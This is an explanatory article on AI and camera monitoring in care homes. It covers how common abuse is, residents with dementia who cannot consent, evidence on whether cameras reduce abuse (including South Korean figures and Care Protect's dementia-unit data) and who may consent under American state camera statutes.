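# AI monitoring of care-home staff and consent for residents who lack capacity

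## Abuse in care homes and consent when a resident lacks capacity

AI monitoring of care homes uses software to analyse video, sound or other sensor data from the places where older people live and receive care, and to report signs of abuse, neglect or accidents. A care home here means any residential setting that provides personal or nursing care, including American nursing homes and assisted living facilities. The provider is the company, charity or public body that runs the home and employs its staff. The software builds on the older practice of installing cameras, which families put in relatives' rooms and providers put in corridors and lounges, hoping to catch or deter abuse. Many of the monitored residents have dementia and cannot give valid consent, and the monitored care workers have seldom had a say.

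### What counts as abuse, and by whom

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Abuse of older people* (2024), defines abuse as a single or repeated act, or failure to act, that harms or distresses an older person within a relationship where trust is expected. Researchers usually split it into five types. Physical abuse covers hitting, kicking and, in several surveys, force-feeding and restraint. Psychological abuse covers threats and angry shouting. Sexual abuse includes assault and exposing someone's body to embarrass them. Financial abuse includes taking a resident's belongings or misusing their signature on documents. Neglect is a failure to give needed care, such as leaving a bedridden person unturned or ignoring a call for help.

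*Do care homes deliver person-centred care?*, a survey of English care home staff, adopts the UK Department of Health's definition of abuse, which depends on the effect on the resident and does not require bad intent. A carer who does not realise that a resident needs a drink can therefore neglect them unintentionally. Neglect is hard to identify on camera because viewers can recognise that care is missing only if they know what should have happened.

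Relatives and other residents, as well as staff, can abuse care-home residents. Botngård, Eide and colleagues (2024) studied abuse by relatives in *Relative-to-resident abuse in Norwegian nursing homes*. The relative who installs a camera or consents to one could be the person the resident needs protection from. Aggression between residents is much more common. In *Estimated Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living*, Pillemer, Teresi and colleagues (2024) studied 930 residents of 14 facilities in New York state and estimated that 15.2% were involved in such aggression in a month. Most of it was verbal; 4.4% of residents were involved in physical aggression. The rate for all aggression was 22.5% in memory care units, which house people with dementia, and 10.3% elsewhere. An earlier study estimated a monthly rate of 20.2% in nursing homes.

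When one resident harms another, the fault, if any, tends to lie with the provider that failed to keep them apart, because residents owe each other no duty of care and may not understand what they are doing. NPR's *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026) describes a 92-year-old Californian who died in 2025 after, according to police testimony, his roommate punched him for being too loud. The home had moved the roommate eight times in four months, the last time into the man's room. Federal inspectors have faulted American nursing homes at least 700 times since the start of 2024 for failing to protect residents from one another. In the first quarter of 2026, they cited homes for this more often than for any other kind of abuse, including abuse by employees. Those counts are a poor guide to which kind is more common, because residents often fight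 in front of other people, while abuse by an aide washing someone behind a closed door may have no witness.

### How common abuse by staff is

The most quoted figure is that about two in three care home workers admit to having abused a resident in the past year. *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) pooled four staff surveys with 1,405 respondents and reported a pooled estimate of 64.2%. WHO (2024) and the United Nations (2025) repeated the figure, but the literature search behind it ended in 2015. It is also the share of workers who admitted to at least one abusive act. The share of residents abused could be higher or lower, because one worker looks after many residents and several workers may abuse the same one.

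For particular types of abuse, Yon and colleagues could set staff reports beside reports from residents. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of abuse, past year | Staff who admitted it | Residents, or relatives on their behalf, who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 64.2% (53.3–73.9) | too few studies |
| Psychological | 32.5% (16.1–54.6) | 33.4% (6.3–78.9) |
| Physical | 9.3% (4.4–18.4) | 14.1% (1.9–58.3) |
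| Neglect | 12.0% (2.6–41.4) | 11.6% (0.4–81.8) |
| Financial | too few studies | 13.8% (0.7–78.3) |
| Sexual | 0.7% (0.04–11.7) | 1.9% (0.03–59.2) |

The two columns look alike, as Yon and colleagues note, but the wide intervals make the similarity less meaningful. The interval for neglect runs from under 1% to over 80%, which is compatible with almost any view of care homes. The resident figures also come from three or four small studies of older people with normal cognition, so they largely leave out people with dementia, who are at higher risk.

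Agaliotis, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Global approaches to older abuse research in institutional care settings*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded that they could not responsibly combine them into a single rate of abuse. Part of the reason is that rates depend on who is asked. Relatives report the most abuse, then staff, and residents report much less. In one Czech study, 46% of staff admitted to psychological abuse over a year, while 10% of residents said they had experienced it. A telephone survey of about 450 people in Michigan with a relative in long-term care found rates of 86.9% for neglect and 40% for sexual abuse. The sexual abuse figure is so far from every other result that it probably reflects the survey more than conditions in Michigan's care homes. Official registries capture mainly extreme cases. Arizona's complaint records held 1,196 allegations of neglect over eight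 years, of which investigators substantiated 535.

The surveys' questions differ just as much. Agaliotis and colleagues counted 81 different descriptions of physical abuse across the studies, and the recall period ranged from four weeks to a year or more. A Norwegian questionnaire on "inadequate care" included entering a room without knocking, which 84% of staff had seen a colleague do in the past four weeks. With such items included, 91% had observed at least one form of inadequate care. Restraint of a resident by a colleague had been seen by 44%. Swiss researchers later used the same questionnaire but counted only three kinds of physical act as physical abuse, and found that 1.4% of staff had witnessed it in four weeks. The thirtyfold gap between 44% and 1.4% looks more like a difference in what the researchers counted than in how gently staff treat residents.

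Nobody knows what share of residents staff abuse in a given year, but the surveys give a rough idea of which kinds of abuse are more common. Minor mistreatment is widespread enough that most workers in the pooled studies admit to some form of abuse, while staff rarely admit to sexual abuse.

### Dementia and the failure to report

The people missing from the resident surveys make up a large part of the care-home population. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in *Long-Term Care Providers and Services Users in the United States*, estimates that 36.7% of the roughly one million people in American residential care communities, which include assisted living, had a dementia diagnosis in 2025. For nursing homes the figure was 41.1% in 2022, according to CDC's *Alzheimer Disease*. Estimates for other countries are higher. Dementia Australia puts the share in permanent residential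 aged care at 54%, and *Do care homes deliver person-centred care?* gives at least two thirds for the UK. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, since the American survey asks homes only about diagnosed cases.

To report abuse, a resident has to understand what happened, remember it, describe it and find someone who believes them. Dementia can prevent any of these. NPR explains that people who can no longer put pain or fear into words may shout, kick or punch instead, and that the aides who undress and wash them change so often that residents may not recognise them. A resident who hits out at bath time could be in pain, confused, or reacting to rough handling the day before. The behaviour looks the same in each case, and observers can always attribute it to dementia.

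Fear stops others from reporting abuse. *Development and psychometric properties of the hospitalized elder abuse questionnaire (HEAQ)* lists dependence on the abuser, shame, and the expectation of not being taken seriously among the barriers for older people. In *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, a 2026 study of professionals who care for older adults, 31 of 37 participants named fear of consequences as a barrier for staff as well as victims. Some worried about losing their jobs or being known as a whistleblower.

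Even when staff know about abuse, it may not be recorded. Pillemer and colleagues used six methods at once to look for aggression between residents. Of the 217 residents they identified as involved over a year, staff reports accounted for 123 and the facilities' own incident reports for 11. In *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*, England's Care Quality Commission describes a dementia home where residents were at risk from other residents' sexualised behaviour. The home had not always referred safeguarding concerns to outside agencies, and one worker thought reporting was the manager's job.

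The main argument for using cameras to protect residents is that a recording can show abuse even if the resident cannot remember it and no colleague dares to report it. But a resident who cannot describe abuse because of an impairment may also be unable to consent to being filmed.

### Capacity, and deciding for someone else

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A diagnosis alone does not show that someone lacks it. *Cognitive and Functional Decline Among Long-Term Care Residents*, a 2025 study of 120,238 people entering long-term care, found that 58.0% had dementia but only 8.7% had severe cognitive impairment on admission. Capacity can also differ between decisions, so a resident may be able to choose her clothes but not manage her savings. Pillemer and colleagues tested residents separately for the ability to consent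 to the research and for the ability to get through a long interview.

An infection or a bad night can also take away a resident's capacity for a few days, so a careful assessor chooses a time when she is at her best and, if the decision can wait, tries again later. To decide about a camera, she would need to understand roughly that it takes pictures of her, that other people will look at them, and that they may show her undressed. She would also need to weigh this against any protection the camera offers. Showing her the live picture on a phone may help her understand better than a consent form would.

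Suppose a woman with advanced dementia fails that test. She cannot explain what the camera on her shelf is, but she turns away whenever she faces it. Her son has found bruises on her arms and wants the camera to stay.

A surrogate is a person with legal authority to decide for a resident who lacks capacity. This can be a guardian, an attorney under a power of attorney or, in some places, simply a relative. If the resident's son holds a power of attorney that covers her care, he may be the one to decide. If it covers only her bank account, he probably is not. Even if he has the authority to decide, that does not determine what he ought to choose.

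Under substituted judgment, the person deciding for a resident tries to make the decision she would have made, based on her known wishes and values. If she never let even her sister help her wash, that counts heavily against a camera, whereas having said she would want someone watching over her in a home counts in favour. There is often little evidence, because few people ever mention how they would feel about a camera in the room while a stranger changes them.

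A best-interests decision is based on what would be best for the resident overall, taking into account her past and present wishes and feelings. The bruises now count in their own right, as do alternatives such as a medical examination or a change of staff, and any distress the camera causes. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses this standard in England and Wales.

A resident who lacks capacity to consent may still object to monitoring, in words or through behaviour such as turning away from a camera, and that objection may count. Unlike a decision made on her behalf, it comes from the resident herself, in the present. Turning away is hard to interpret because she may dislike being watched or may only dislike a blinking light. Someone could cover the light or move the device and see whether she still turns away. If she does object to being monitored, what others must do depends on the law. Some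 American camera statutes let an objection block the device, while a best-interests approach weighs it with everything else. Anyone who would treat her flinching from an aide as possible evidence of abuse has little reason to dismiss her turning away from a camera as meaningless.

### Four monitoring arrangements

What the son is deciding also depends on who will hold the recording and who will look at it. Four arrangements differ on this.

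A family camera is a device that a resident or relative installs in the resident's room and controls. Relatives can watch remotely, and the home sees the footage only if they share it. In *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space*, Levy, Kilgour and Berridge (2019) describe how Lisa Papp-Richards bought a $199 camera for her mother's room in a Minnesota nursing home in 2017. Staff reportedly unplugged it and turned it away from the bed, and a family member bolted it to the furniture. The state health department sided with the family. Some families hide the camera to confirm a suspicion, and others display it as a deterrent. It can also record a roommate, visitors and every aide who comes in.

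A provider camera is one that the care home installs and controls. The home's managers decide who views the footage, subject to any legal rights of inspectors, police or the people filmed. These cameras mostly cover shared space. In CDC's 2025 survey, a little over half of the American residential care communities with a dementia unit, or serving only people with dementia, had security cameras in common areas. *A Review of the International Evidence of the Effectiveness of the Use of CCTV* (Davidson, McCartan and Best, 2020) reports that guidance from Northern Ireland's care regulator rules out cameras in rooms where residents normally receive personal care, so they don't cover the places where a worker is most often alone with a resident. Much of the footage may also go unwatched. Ireland's National Disability Authority, quoted in the same review, warned that the volume would make it difficult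 and expensive to review "even a sample". In the Northern Irish scandals at Dunmurry Manor and Muckamore Abbey Hospital, staff or relatives raised the alarm before investigators turned to the recordings.

A provider that runs its own cameras can pay another organisation to have human reviewers check samples of otherwise unwatched footage and report what they find. Who controls the recordings depends on the contract between the two organisations. The arrangement is attractive because the reviewers have no colleagues to protect, but they are strangers to the resident, and nobody watches the footage outside the samples.

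Under automated monitoring, software analyses images, sound or other sensor data and alerts a nurse, manager or relative when an event of concern may have occurred. The system doesn't need a camera. Davidson and colleagues describe sensors that call for help when a person falls or stops moving for some time, and that detect changes of habit such as sleeping less or using the bathroom more. Whoever installs the system usually controls it, though the software supplier may store the data and set what counts as an event. People may never see or hear most of the material, even though the software has processed all of it. The same software can run on a camera no matter who owns it, so a family camera that messages a daughter's phone whenever it detects movement by the bed is also a form of automated monitoring.

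## Whether cameras reduce abuse

A camera protects a resident only by changing what people do. It may deter a worker from abuse. A relative or manager may discover abuse on the recording, or use it to prove abuse they already suspected. The provider may then dismiss the worker, or a court may convict them. A supervisor may also notice that a well-meaning aide lifts residents badly, and teach the aide a safer way. Each of these effects depends on different conditions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

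### What a camera needs in order to work

A camera deters abuse only if workers know about it, expect someone to look at the recording, and think of that before they act. Someone stealing from a bedside drawer has more time to consider the camera than an aide whom a frightened resident has just punched. A hidden camera deters nobody until staff learn about it, but a visible one may deter them even when it is unplugged, at least until they notice that managers never mention the footage.

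Cameras reveal unsuspected abuse only if someone reviews the recordings without a particular incident in mind and recognises the abuse. Rough handling filmed from the ceiling can look like a hurried transfer from bed to chair.

Proving suspected abuse takes less viewing than discovering it. A daughter who finds a fresh bruise knows roughly when to look, so she needs an hour or two of footage rather than a month of it, provided the recording still exists. Care Protect, a British company that reviews footage for care homes, normally deletes recordings after 30 days but can keep footage of an incident for up to a year, according to *Submission to the Committee for Health* (Farmer, 2025), which its operations director wrote for the Northern Ireland Assembly. If the daughter learns in March about something that happened in January, the footage will probably have been deleted.

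Even good evidence does not remove an offender unless someone with authority acts on it. *Care Worker Who Groped a Mother in Her 80s With Dementia* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) describes a case from an elder-care centre in Suwon, South Korea, apparently not a residential home. Footage from a home camera showed that a care worker in his seventies had sexually abused a woman with severe dementia several times. When her family complained, the centre defended him despite the footage, calling him a man with a lot of love. He resigned only later, and a court gave him a suspended sentence.

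To correct poor technique from footage, a care home needs a viewer who recognises good technique and a manager with time to train staff, but it doesn't need to find anyone at fault. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2020 review for Northern Ireland's care regulator is the main survey of this evidence, describe Canadian research that used footage of 227 falls in two care homes. The researchers attributed 41% of the falls to shifts in body weight, often connected with the design of rooms and furniture. Clinicians filmed by researchers on an Australian hospital spinal unit became more attentive to one another. Neither study concerned abuse, but both used recordings to find something that people could change.

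### Why incident counts mislead

The number of reported incidents depends on how many abusive acts occur and what share of them is discovered. Cameras can change both, so comparing reports from before and after installation doesn't by itself show whether cameras reduce abuse.

Official figures can make cameras appear to have failed even when they have reduced abuse, because managers learn of a larger share of the abuse that remains. Suppose staff in a group of homes commit 100 abusive acts a month and managers learn of 10. After cameras are installed, staff commit 50, and managers learn of 15 because the footage exposes 30% of them. The official figure has risen by half even though abuse has halved.

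Cameras can greatly increase the share of incidents that comes to light. Davidson and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Hill in a residential treatment centre for adolescents, where security staff watched 14 young people at night by video while other staff stayed awake in the building. Over six weeks, the video watchers recorded 459 risky activities and the staff in the building recorded 6. This was one small study, and it counted what the teenagers did, not what staff did to them. Still, at those rates, a year of video would produce about 76 times as many recorded risky activities as a year of ordinary supervision, even if the teenagers' behaviour stayed the same.

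Cameras may record fewer incidents without residents being any safer if abuse moves out of view. Care Protect puts no cameras in bathrooms, and a worker who knows this can wait until the bathroom door is shut. Ireland's National Disability Authority, quoted by Davidson and colleagues, warned in its advice against CCTV in residential disability centres that abuse can continue out of the camera's view in a home with a negative culture.

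Rules and publicity also affect the number of abuse reports. In *Elder abuse reports rise every year as South Gyeongnam Province steps up*, Herald Business reports that officials in the South Korean province recorded 1,787 reports of elder abuse in 2025, up from 1,634 the year before. The officials attributed the rise to awareness campaigns and training for people legally required to report abuse, rather than to a surge in abuse. Penalties could lower the number, either because managers prevent abuse or because they keep quiet about it. From 2026, according to another Herald Business article, South Korea lowers the official rating of any long-term care facility where an elder protection agency finds abuse, and excludes it from bonus payments.

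A sound study would therefore need a measure that works the same way with and without cameras. For instance, outside clinicians could examine residents for unexplained injuries without knowing which homes had cameras. A government introducing cameras gradually could choose by lot which homes got them first. Davidson and colleagues describe high-quality research of this kind as challenging but certainly possible.

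### What the research reviews found

Davidson and colleagues, at Queen's University Belfast, searched ten databases and included 25 studies, nearly all published since 2009. Fifteen were qualitative, so the researchers mostly interviewed or observed people and did not measure rates. The reviewers judged the quality of the studies "reasonably low". Very few of the studies had tested CCTV in care homes, and many dealt with related technologies, such as sensors for older people living alone. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient research evidence to support using CCTV in care homes.

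None of the few studies with a comparison group measured abuse. In one trial, 46 frail older people given smart-home equipment kept their physical and cognitive abilities better than 67 who went without, but all of them lived in their own homes. Another project calculated the costs of remote health monitoring. The study closest to care-home surveillance followed Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia, comparing 170 under surveillance technology with 22 in physical restraints. The surveillance group had a better quality of life, but the researchers could not attribute this to the technology after adjusting for other differences between the groups. The restrained residents were probably worse off to begin with.

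Hayward's 2017 review, which Davidson and colleagues include, covered 43 papers on camera surveillance of people with disabilities in residential care. Hayward found no clear evidence that cameras protected residents' welfare. Residents disliked them, staff were suspicious of them, and they were expensive and difficult to test in a trial. These residents differ from people with dementia in a nursing home, but in both settings staff give intimate care, out of sight, to people who may struggle to report what happens.

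"Insufficient evidence" here means that nobody knows whether cameras reduce abuse or by how much, not that they fail. The case for cameras is less obvious than the case for parachutes, which, as Davidson and colleagues recall from an old joke, have never been tested in a randomised trial either. Everyone can see how a parachute works and what happens without one, whereas a camera's effect depends on who workers think is watching and whether managers are willing to look. The uncertainty matters in Northern Ireland, where the regulator's guidance expects a provider to be able to demonstrate that the use of CCTV outweighs any interference with residents' privacy or dignity. Davidson and colleagues add that cameras should also do better than less intrusive alternatives.

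Farmer criticises the Belfast review for its narrow base, its shortage of long-term data and its rapid method, which may have missed relevant work. Those criticisms are fair, but they make any conclusion less certain, including a favourable one. Farmer also cites a 2023 Swedish study in which researchers interviewed staff, mainly night workers, at three nursing homes with surveillance cameras. The reported benefits included fewer needless disturbances at night, better sleep and less use of sedatives. If these hold up, they are good reasons to install night cameras, but they have little to do with abuse.

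### Abuse figures after South Korea required cameras

Some governments have introduced cameras in care homes without waiting for trials. South Australia tested them in some of its homes, and South Korea made them compulsory in nursing homes and smaller group homes for older people from 22 June 2023. A government manual, *Computer Manual for Registering CCTV at Long-Term Care Institutions* (2024), gives preventing abuse as one purpose of the Korean requirement. South Korea also publishes yearly counts of confirmed elder abuse by location, so the requirement might seem to offer a natural experiment.

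Korean agencies confirmed 536 cases of elder abuse in residential facilities in 2021, before cameras became compulsory, according to Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Elder Abuse Due to Prolonged COVID-19*. In 2025, when cameras were compulsory, they confirmed 614, according to Herald Business. On those numbers alone, confirmed abuse rose by 15%. Care homes could next be compared with two settings that the requirement did not cover, day-care centres and older people's own homes. Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan City Supports Installation of CCTV to Prevent Elder Abuse* reports that the rule excludes day and night care facilities. For older people's own homes, the earlier counts are marked "about" because they are calculated from 2020 percentages in Asia Business Daily's *Today is 'Elder Abuse Prevention Day'*.

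| Where the abuse took place | Confirmed cases before the requirement | Confirmed cases in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential facilities | 536 (2021) | 614 | +15% |
| Day-use facilities | 87 (2021) | 87 | 0% |
| Residential facilities | about 520 (2020) | 614 | +18% |
| Older people's own homes | about 5,510 (2020) | 7,076 | +28% |

Compared with day centres, care homes either became more abusive or got better at detecting abuse. They did relatively well compared with private homes, which could be read as evidence that cameras held back a national rise in abuse. The apparent effect changes direction depending on the comparison, so the figures can't show whether cameras reduce abuse.

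These figures have other defects. None of the counts adjusts for the number of people living in care homes or attending day centres each year. The number of agencies investigating abuse grew from 34 in 2020 to 39 in 2025. Ulsan's city government planned to pay for cameras in 50 of the city's 116 day and night care facilities, so some facilities in the supposedly camera-free comparison group may have had cameras. *Review of Elder Abuse in South Korea Based on 15-Year National Data* (Kwon and Kwon, 2025) found that abuse in nursing homes increased between 2008 and 2022, before the requirement began. In an earlier report, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA) argued that official counts of abuse in institutions were probably too low because victims reported only some of it.

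The Korean rule also makes cameras compulsory without requiring homes to film in bedrooms. According to the South Korean Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Q&A on Installing and Operating CCTV at Long-Term Care Institutions* (2023), every home needs cameras in its shared living areas, corridors leading to bedrooms, entrances, therapy and activity rooms, dining rooms and lifts. Bedrooms need them as well, but the home may film there only if all the residents, or all their guardians, agree. Otherwise it must disconnect the bedroom camera from the recorder. The registration system also has a category for homes that have consent to install no cameras. A home can therefore obey the law without recording anything at the bedside, and a national count cannot distinguish such homes from those that film every room.

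Counts of confirmed abuse can change substantially in a short time. In Japan, confirmed cases of abuse by care workers rose 31%, from 856 in fiscal 2022 to 1,123 in fiscal 2023, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Results of the Fiscal 2023 Survey on Responses Under the Elder Abuse Prevention Act* (2025). The ministry's next report, *Results of the Fiscal 2024 Survey* (2026), gives 1,220 cases for fiscal 2024. Changes this large would make a modest effect of cameras very hard to detect.

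### Care Protect's two dementia units

Care Protect's data come from its cameras inside care homes at 21 British sites, most of them dementia units. The cameras are in communal areas and, where the resident has consented or someone has made a best-interests decision, in bedrooms. They record when they sense motion, and nobody watches live. Reviewers with backgrounds in nursing, social work and allied health later look at samples of the recordings and at footage of incidents that the home asks about. They send the home colour-graded reports. Red means that someone came to harm or that a significant event needs urgent action. Amber means a near miss or a training need, such as an unsafe way of moving a resident.

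Farmer submitted figures from two units as evidence on a Bill that would regulate CCTV in Northern Ireland's care settings. The English unit's figures cover March to November 2023, and the Northern Irish unit's cover November 2024 to July 2025. Both sets leave out the reviews that homes requested.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English unit, 24 beds: average reports per month | 54.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
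| English unit: red reports in the quarter | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Northern Irish unit, 22 beds: average reports per month | 12.7 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Northern Irish unit: red reports in the quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reports fell by 62.6% in one unit and by half in the other. Neither fall was probably due to chance. Even in the smaller Northern Irish unit, reports fell from 38 in the first quarter to 19 in the third, and chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large if the incidents were independent of one another. The figures are compatible with the company's explanation that staff read the reports, had some training and began to work more safely.

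Almost all of the 382 reports from the two units were about technique, with 374 rated amber and eight red. The red reports all came from the English unit and fell from five in the first quarter to two and then one in the last, but these numbers are small. Even if the risk of harm had not changed, a split at least as lopsided as five to one between the first and last quarters would occur about one time in five. The red category also covers more than abuse. It includes harm to staff and might include a bad fall.

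Nearly the whole fall in monthly reports from the English unit happened between May and June, which doesn't look much like steady improvement. There were 55, 40 and 68 reports in the first three months, 26 in June, and then 32, 21, 25, 11 and 25. The home may have run a training course, a careless worker may have left, or the reviewers and the manager may have agreed to stop reporting some recurring minor matter. Any of these would produce the same quarterly averages, and Farmer doesn't discuss the drop.

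There was no comparison unit without cameras, and there are no figures from before the cameras started. These gaps matter especially for Farmer's claim that the presence of the system is "a decisive deterrent". A deterrent should work from the day staff learn that the cameras are on, which is before the first month's count begins. The table therefore leaves out any abuse that the cameras stopped on their first day, as well as any that moved into the bathrooms.

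The reviewers who counted the incidents work for the company that sells the service. That doesn't make them dishonest, and Farmer stresses that they can take a concern to the regulator if the home ignores it. But an amber rating is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who has already reported the same awkward lift ten times may not report it again. The usual remedy is to have outsiders grade a shuffled set of clips without knowing which month each came from. This would have to be arranged in advance, because clips in which the reviewers saw nothing wrong are deleted after 30 days.

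The numbers of reports from the two units differ so much that the reviewers probably judged footage differently or watched different amounts of it. The Northern Irish unit began with fewer reports a month than the English unit had at the end, so either its care was far better from the start or the two sets of reports did not measure the same thing. Farmer states that reviewers sampled 90 minutes of footage a day from the English unit, 30 from communal areas and 60 from private rooms, but there is no such figure for the Northern Irish unit.

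Farmer stresses that 257 of the English unit's 303 reports came from private rooms. Reviewers watched twice as much footage from private rooms, however, so it is fairer to compare reports per hour of footage. Private rooms produced about 0.93 reports per hour and communal areas about 0.33, which is nearly a threefold difference, while the raw totals suggest more than fivefold. All eight red reports also came from private rooms. These findings count against the common compromise of putting cameras only in lounges and corridors.

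### How much a small sample can catch

Care Protect limits its routine sampling in private rooms to 0.35% of the resident's time, or about five minutes a day. This protects privacy but also restricts what reviewers can find.

If an aide slaps a resident once, at a random moment of the day, the chance that the slap falls within the sampled five minutes is about 1 in 285. If the aide does it every day for a month, the chance that reviewers see at least one slap is still only about 10%. The chances are higher if reviewers sample only footage with movement in it, as they sensibly might, since a sleeping resident doesn't set off a motion sensor. If there are three hours of movement in the room each day, reviewers would have a nearly 3% chance of seeing a single slap and about a 57% chance of seeing at least one in a month of daily slaps.

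Bad technique is much easier to detect. An aide who lifts residents wrongly probably does so on every shift, with every resident, so brief samples of footage will soon include an example. Sampling therefore detects habits better than rare acts of violence, which fits the hundreds of amber reports. After a month without red reports, the manager still knows little about whether anyone was hurt in the 99.65% of the time that was not sampled.

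Cameras might still deter abuse when reviewers watch only a sample of the footage, because staff don't know which five minutes a reviewer will choose. But the deterrent will last only if staff keep overestimating the chance of being reviewed, and they can judge that chance better the longer they work under the system.

### Footage as evidence in individual cases

Farmer claims that systems like Care Protect's could have prevented the Northern Irish scandals at Dunmurry Manor and Muckamore Abbey. Nine months of reports from two other units cannot establish that. The history of the scandals better supports recording as a way to prove abuse than as a way to prevent it.

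In 2011 the BBC's *Panorama* programme secretly filmed staff abusing patients at Winterbourne View, an English hospital for people with learning disabilities. The footage brought the abuse to national attention, but according to Davidson and colleagues, staff or relatives had already identified concerns, as in the two Northern Irish cases. At Muckamore Abbey, the recordings then revealed further concerns.

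Japan's figures also suggest that detecting abuse depends heavily on people speaking up. In fiscal 2024, facility staff made up 27.4% of those who reported suspected abuse by care workers, managers 18.2% and relatives 14.6%, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

Research on cameras in public places shows a similar difference between preventing crime and solving it. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies by Welsh and Farrington, who found that public cameras reduce crime in some circumstances, but perhaps less than their widespread use would suggest. Other research found benefits in car parks and little effect in residential areas. Cameras have a better record of helping to solve crimes. Ashby studied 251,195 crimes recorded by the British Transport Police and found that CCTV was available in 45% of cases and useful in 29%, or roughly two thirds of the cases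 where it was available. Having footage significantly raised the chance of solving most types of crime, except concealed ones such as fraud and drug possession.

Footage may be more useful in a care home than at a railway station, provided that the camera covers the right room. Railway police often need footage to identify a stranger, whereas a care-home manager can usually identify the person from the rota. The manager lacks a reliable account of what happened, particularly when the only people present were the suspect and a resident with dementia.

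Although the evidence that cameras deter abuse is weak, the strongest argument for them is that a recording can show what happened to a particular resident, which is useful whether or not a controlled trial has been done. A son who finds bruises on his mother's arms wants to know what caused them. If the recording shows an aide gripping her arms, he has evidence that a manager or the police will find hard to dismiss. If it shows her knocking them against the bed rail, he can ask for padding, and an innocent aide keeps her job.

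This argument supports putting a camera in a room where someone already suspects abuse, until the suspicion is resolved. It gives much less support to permanent cameras in every bedroom, where most of the footage will show residents who are not being abused, including while they are getting dressed.

Defenders of permanent recording have a strong argument that cameras installed only on suspicion can miss the residents who most need them. A resident with no visitors, whose carers cover for one another, may be abused for years without anyone thinking to install a camera. But permanent recording helps her only if someone reviews the footage without a prior reason to, and thorough review is expensive. If a unit has 24 bedrooms with three hours of movement a day in each, there are 72 hours of footage to watch daily, enough to occupy nine reviewers for a full eight-hour shift.

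## Who consents under American camera statutes

In 2017 Mary Ann Papp, a 75-year-old resident of the Neilson Place nursing home in Bemidji, Minnesota, developed a serious foot infection. Her daughter doubted that staff were looking after her properly and installed the camera described earlier. When staff reportedly interfered with it, the family complained to the Minnesota Department of Health. The state had no law on cameras in residents' rooms at the time, but in May the department upheld the family's right to use one. Levy and colleagues call this the first ruling of its kind.

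The ruling settled a dispute between a family and a care home, but it left open what should happen when a resident cannot decide about a camera, when she dislikes the one her daughter has chosen, or when her roommate doesn't want to be filmed. Minnesota addressed those questions in a 2019 statute, and other states have answered them differently.

### Which states have camera laws

Texas passed the first care-home camera law in 2001. Levy and colleagues, writing in early 2019, found seven states with laws or regulations. Legislative staff counted 19 by February 2025 in the Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025), and 17 of those also covered assisted living. KFF Health News' *Why Cameras Are Popping Up in Eldercare Facilities* lists 18. Lori Smetanka, who directs an advocacy group for long-term care residents, told KFF Health News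 that the pandemic had helped the cause because homes had locked families out for months.

More bills followed in 2025. The Florida staff were analysing one that would give residents a right to install cameras. Minnesota senators introduced another in April, according to Legiplex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF3240* (2025), but the 2025 edition of Minnesota's camera statute shows no amendment later than 2022. In Arizona, a camera bill passed the House by a wide margin for the second year but did not get a floor vote in the Senate, which its sponsor blamed on industry groups.

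These laws mainly govern family cameras. Illinois law defines authorised monitoring as a resident's use of a device in her own room, so a camera that the provider installs for its own purposes falls outside the definition. Washington law bars nursing homes from monitoring a resident with audio or video equipment unless she has asked for it.

Levy and colleagues sort the provisions into seven kinds of constraint:

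| Kind of constraint | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Consent forms, notice to the home, penalties for retaliation |
| Technological | Permitted equipment, tampering |
| Visual | Signs, and cameras in plain sight |
| Spatial | Where the camera points, and who changes rooms |
| Temporal | Hours and length of recording |
| Situational | Reasons needed to start recording, and occasions when it must pause |
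| Litigation | Use of recordings as evidence, and who can be sued |

### From the doctor's finding to the signed form

A resident with capacity makes her own decision about a camera. In Texas, the Health and Safety Code's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring* allows only her to request one, even if she has signed a power of attorney.

A surrogate can act only if the resident lacks capacity for this particular decision. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act*, a clinician must find that the resident cannot understand and appreciate the nature and consequences of electronic monitoring. Under the Texas Administrative Code, a physician must determine whether the resident has the capacity to request monitoring, and the determination must go in the resident's clinical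 record.

The table compares what happens next. Its last column describes the nursing-home rule in the Washington Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring equipment* (2008).

| | Illinois | Minnesota | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds incapacity | Her physician | Her medical professional | Her physician, unless a court has already ruled | Not specified |
| Who may consent for her, in order | Health care agent; resident's representative; spouse; parent; one adult child; one adult sibling | Court-appointed guardian; health care agent; a person she designated in writing | Person named in a medical power of attorney or advance directive; spouse; one adult child; a majority of available adult children; parents; a person she identified earlier, or her nearest relative | "Surrogate decision maker", for video |
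| Must someone ask her first? | Yes, with an employee of the home present | Yes | No such step | No such step |
| Does her objection block the camera? | Yes | Yes | No such provision | Monitoring must stop if she no longer wants it |

A guardian's place in this order varies by state. If a Texas court has declared the resident incapable, only her guardian may request a camera. In Illinois, a plenary guardian, who has full court-granted authority over the resident's personal affairs, can consent without going through the list.

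In Minnesota, a daughter can consent to a camera for her mother only if her mother named her as a representative or a court appointed her. Illinois and Texas let relatives act by default, which helps families who never did the paperwork but draws relatives into disputes with one another. In Illinois, a daughter needs the written consent of all her adult siblings, so one brother can stop her. In Texas, she can act despite his objection if a majority of the available children agree with her.

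Washington's camera rule gives no order of priority for who consents on a resident's behalf. For medical decisions, *Wash. Rev. Code § 7.70.065* ranks the possible decision-makers, from the guardian down to adult siblings. A home might reasonably use that list for cameras, but the camera rule doesn't refer to it, and a camera is not obviously medical care.

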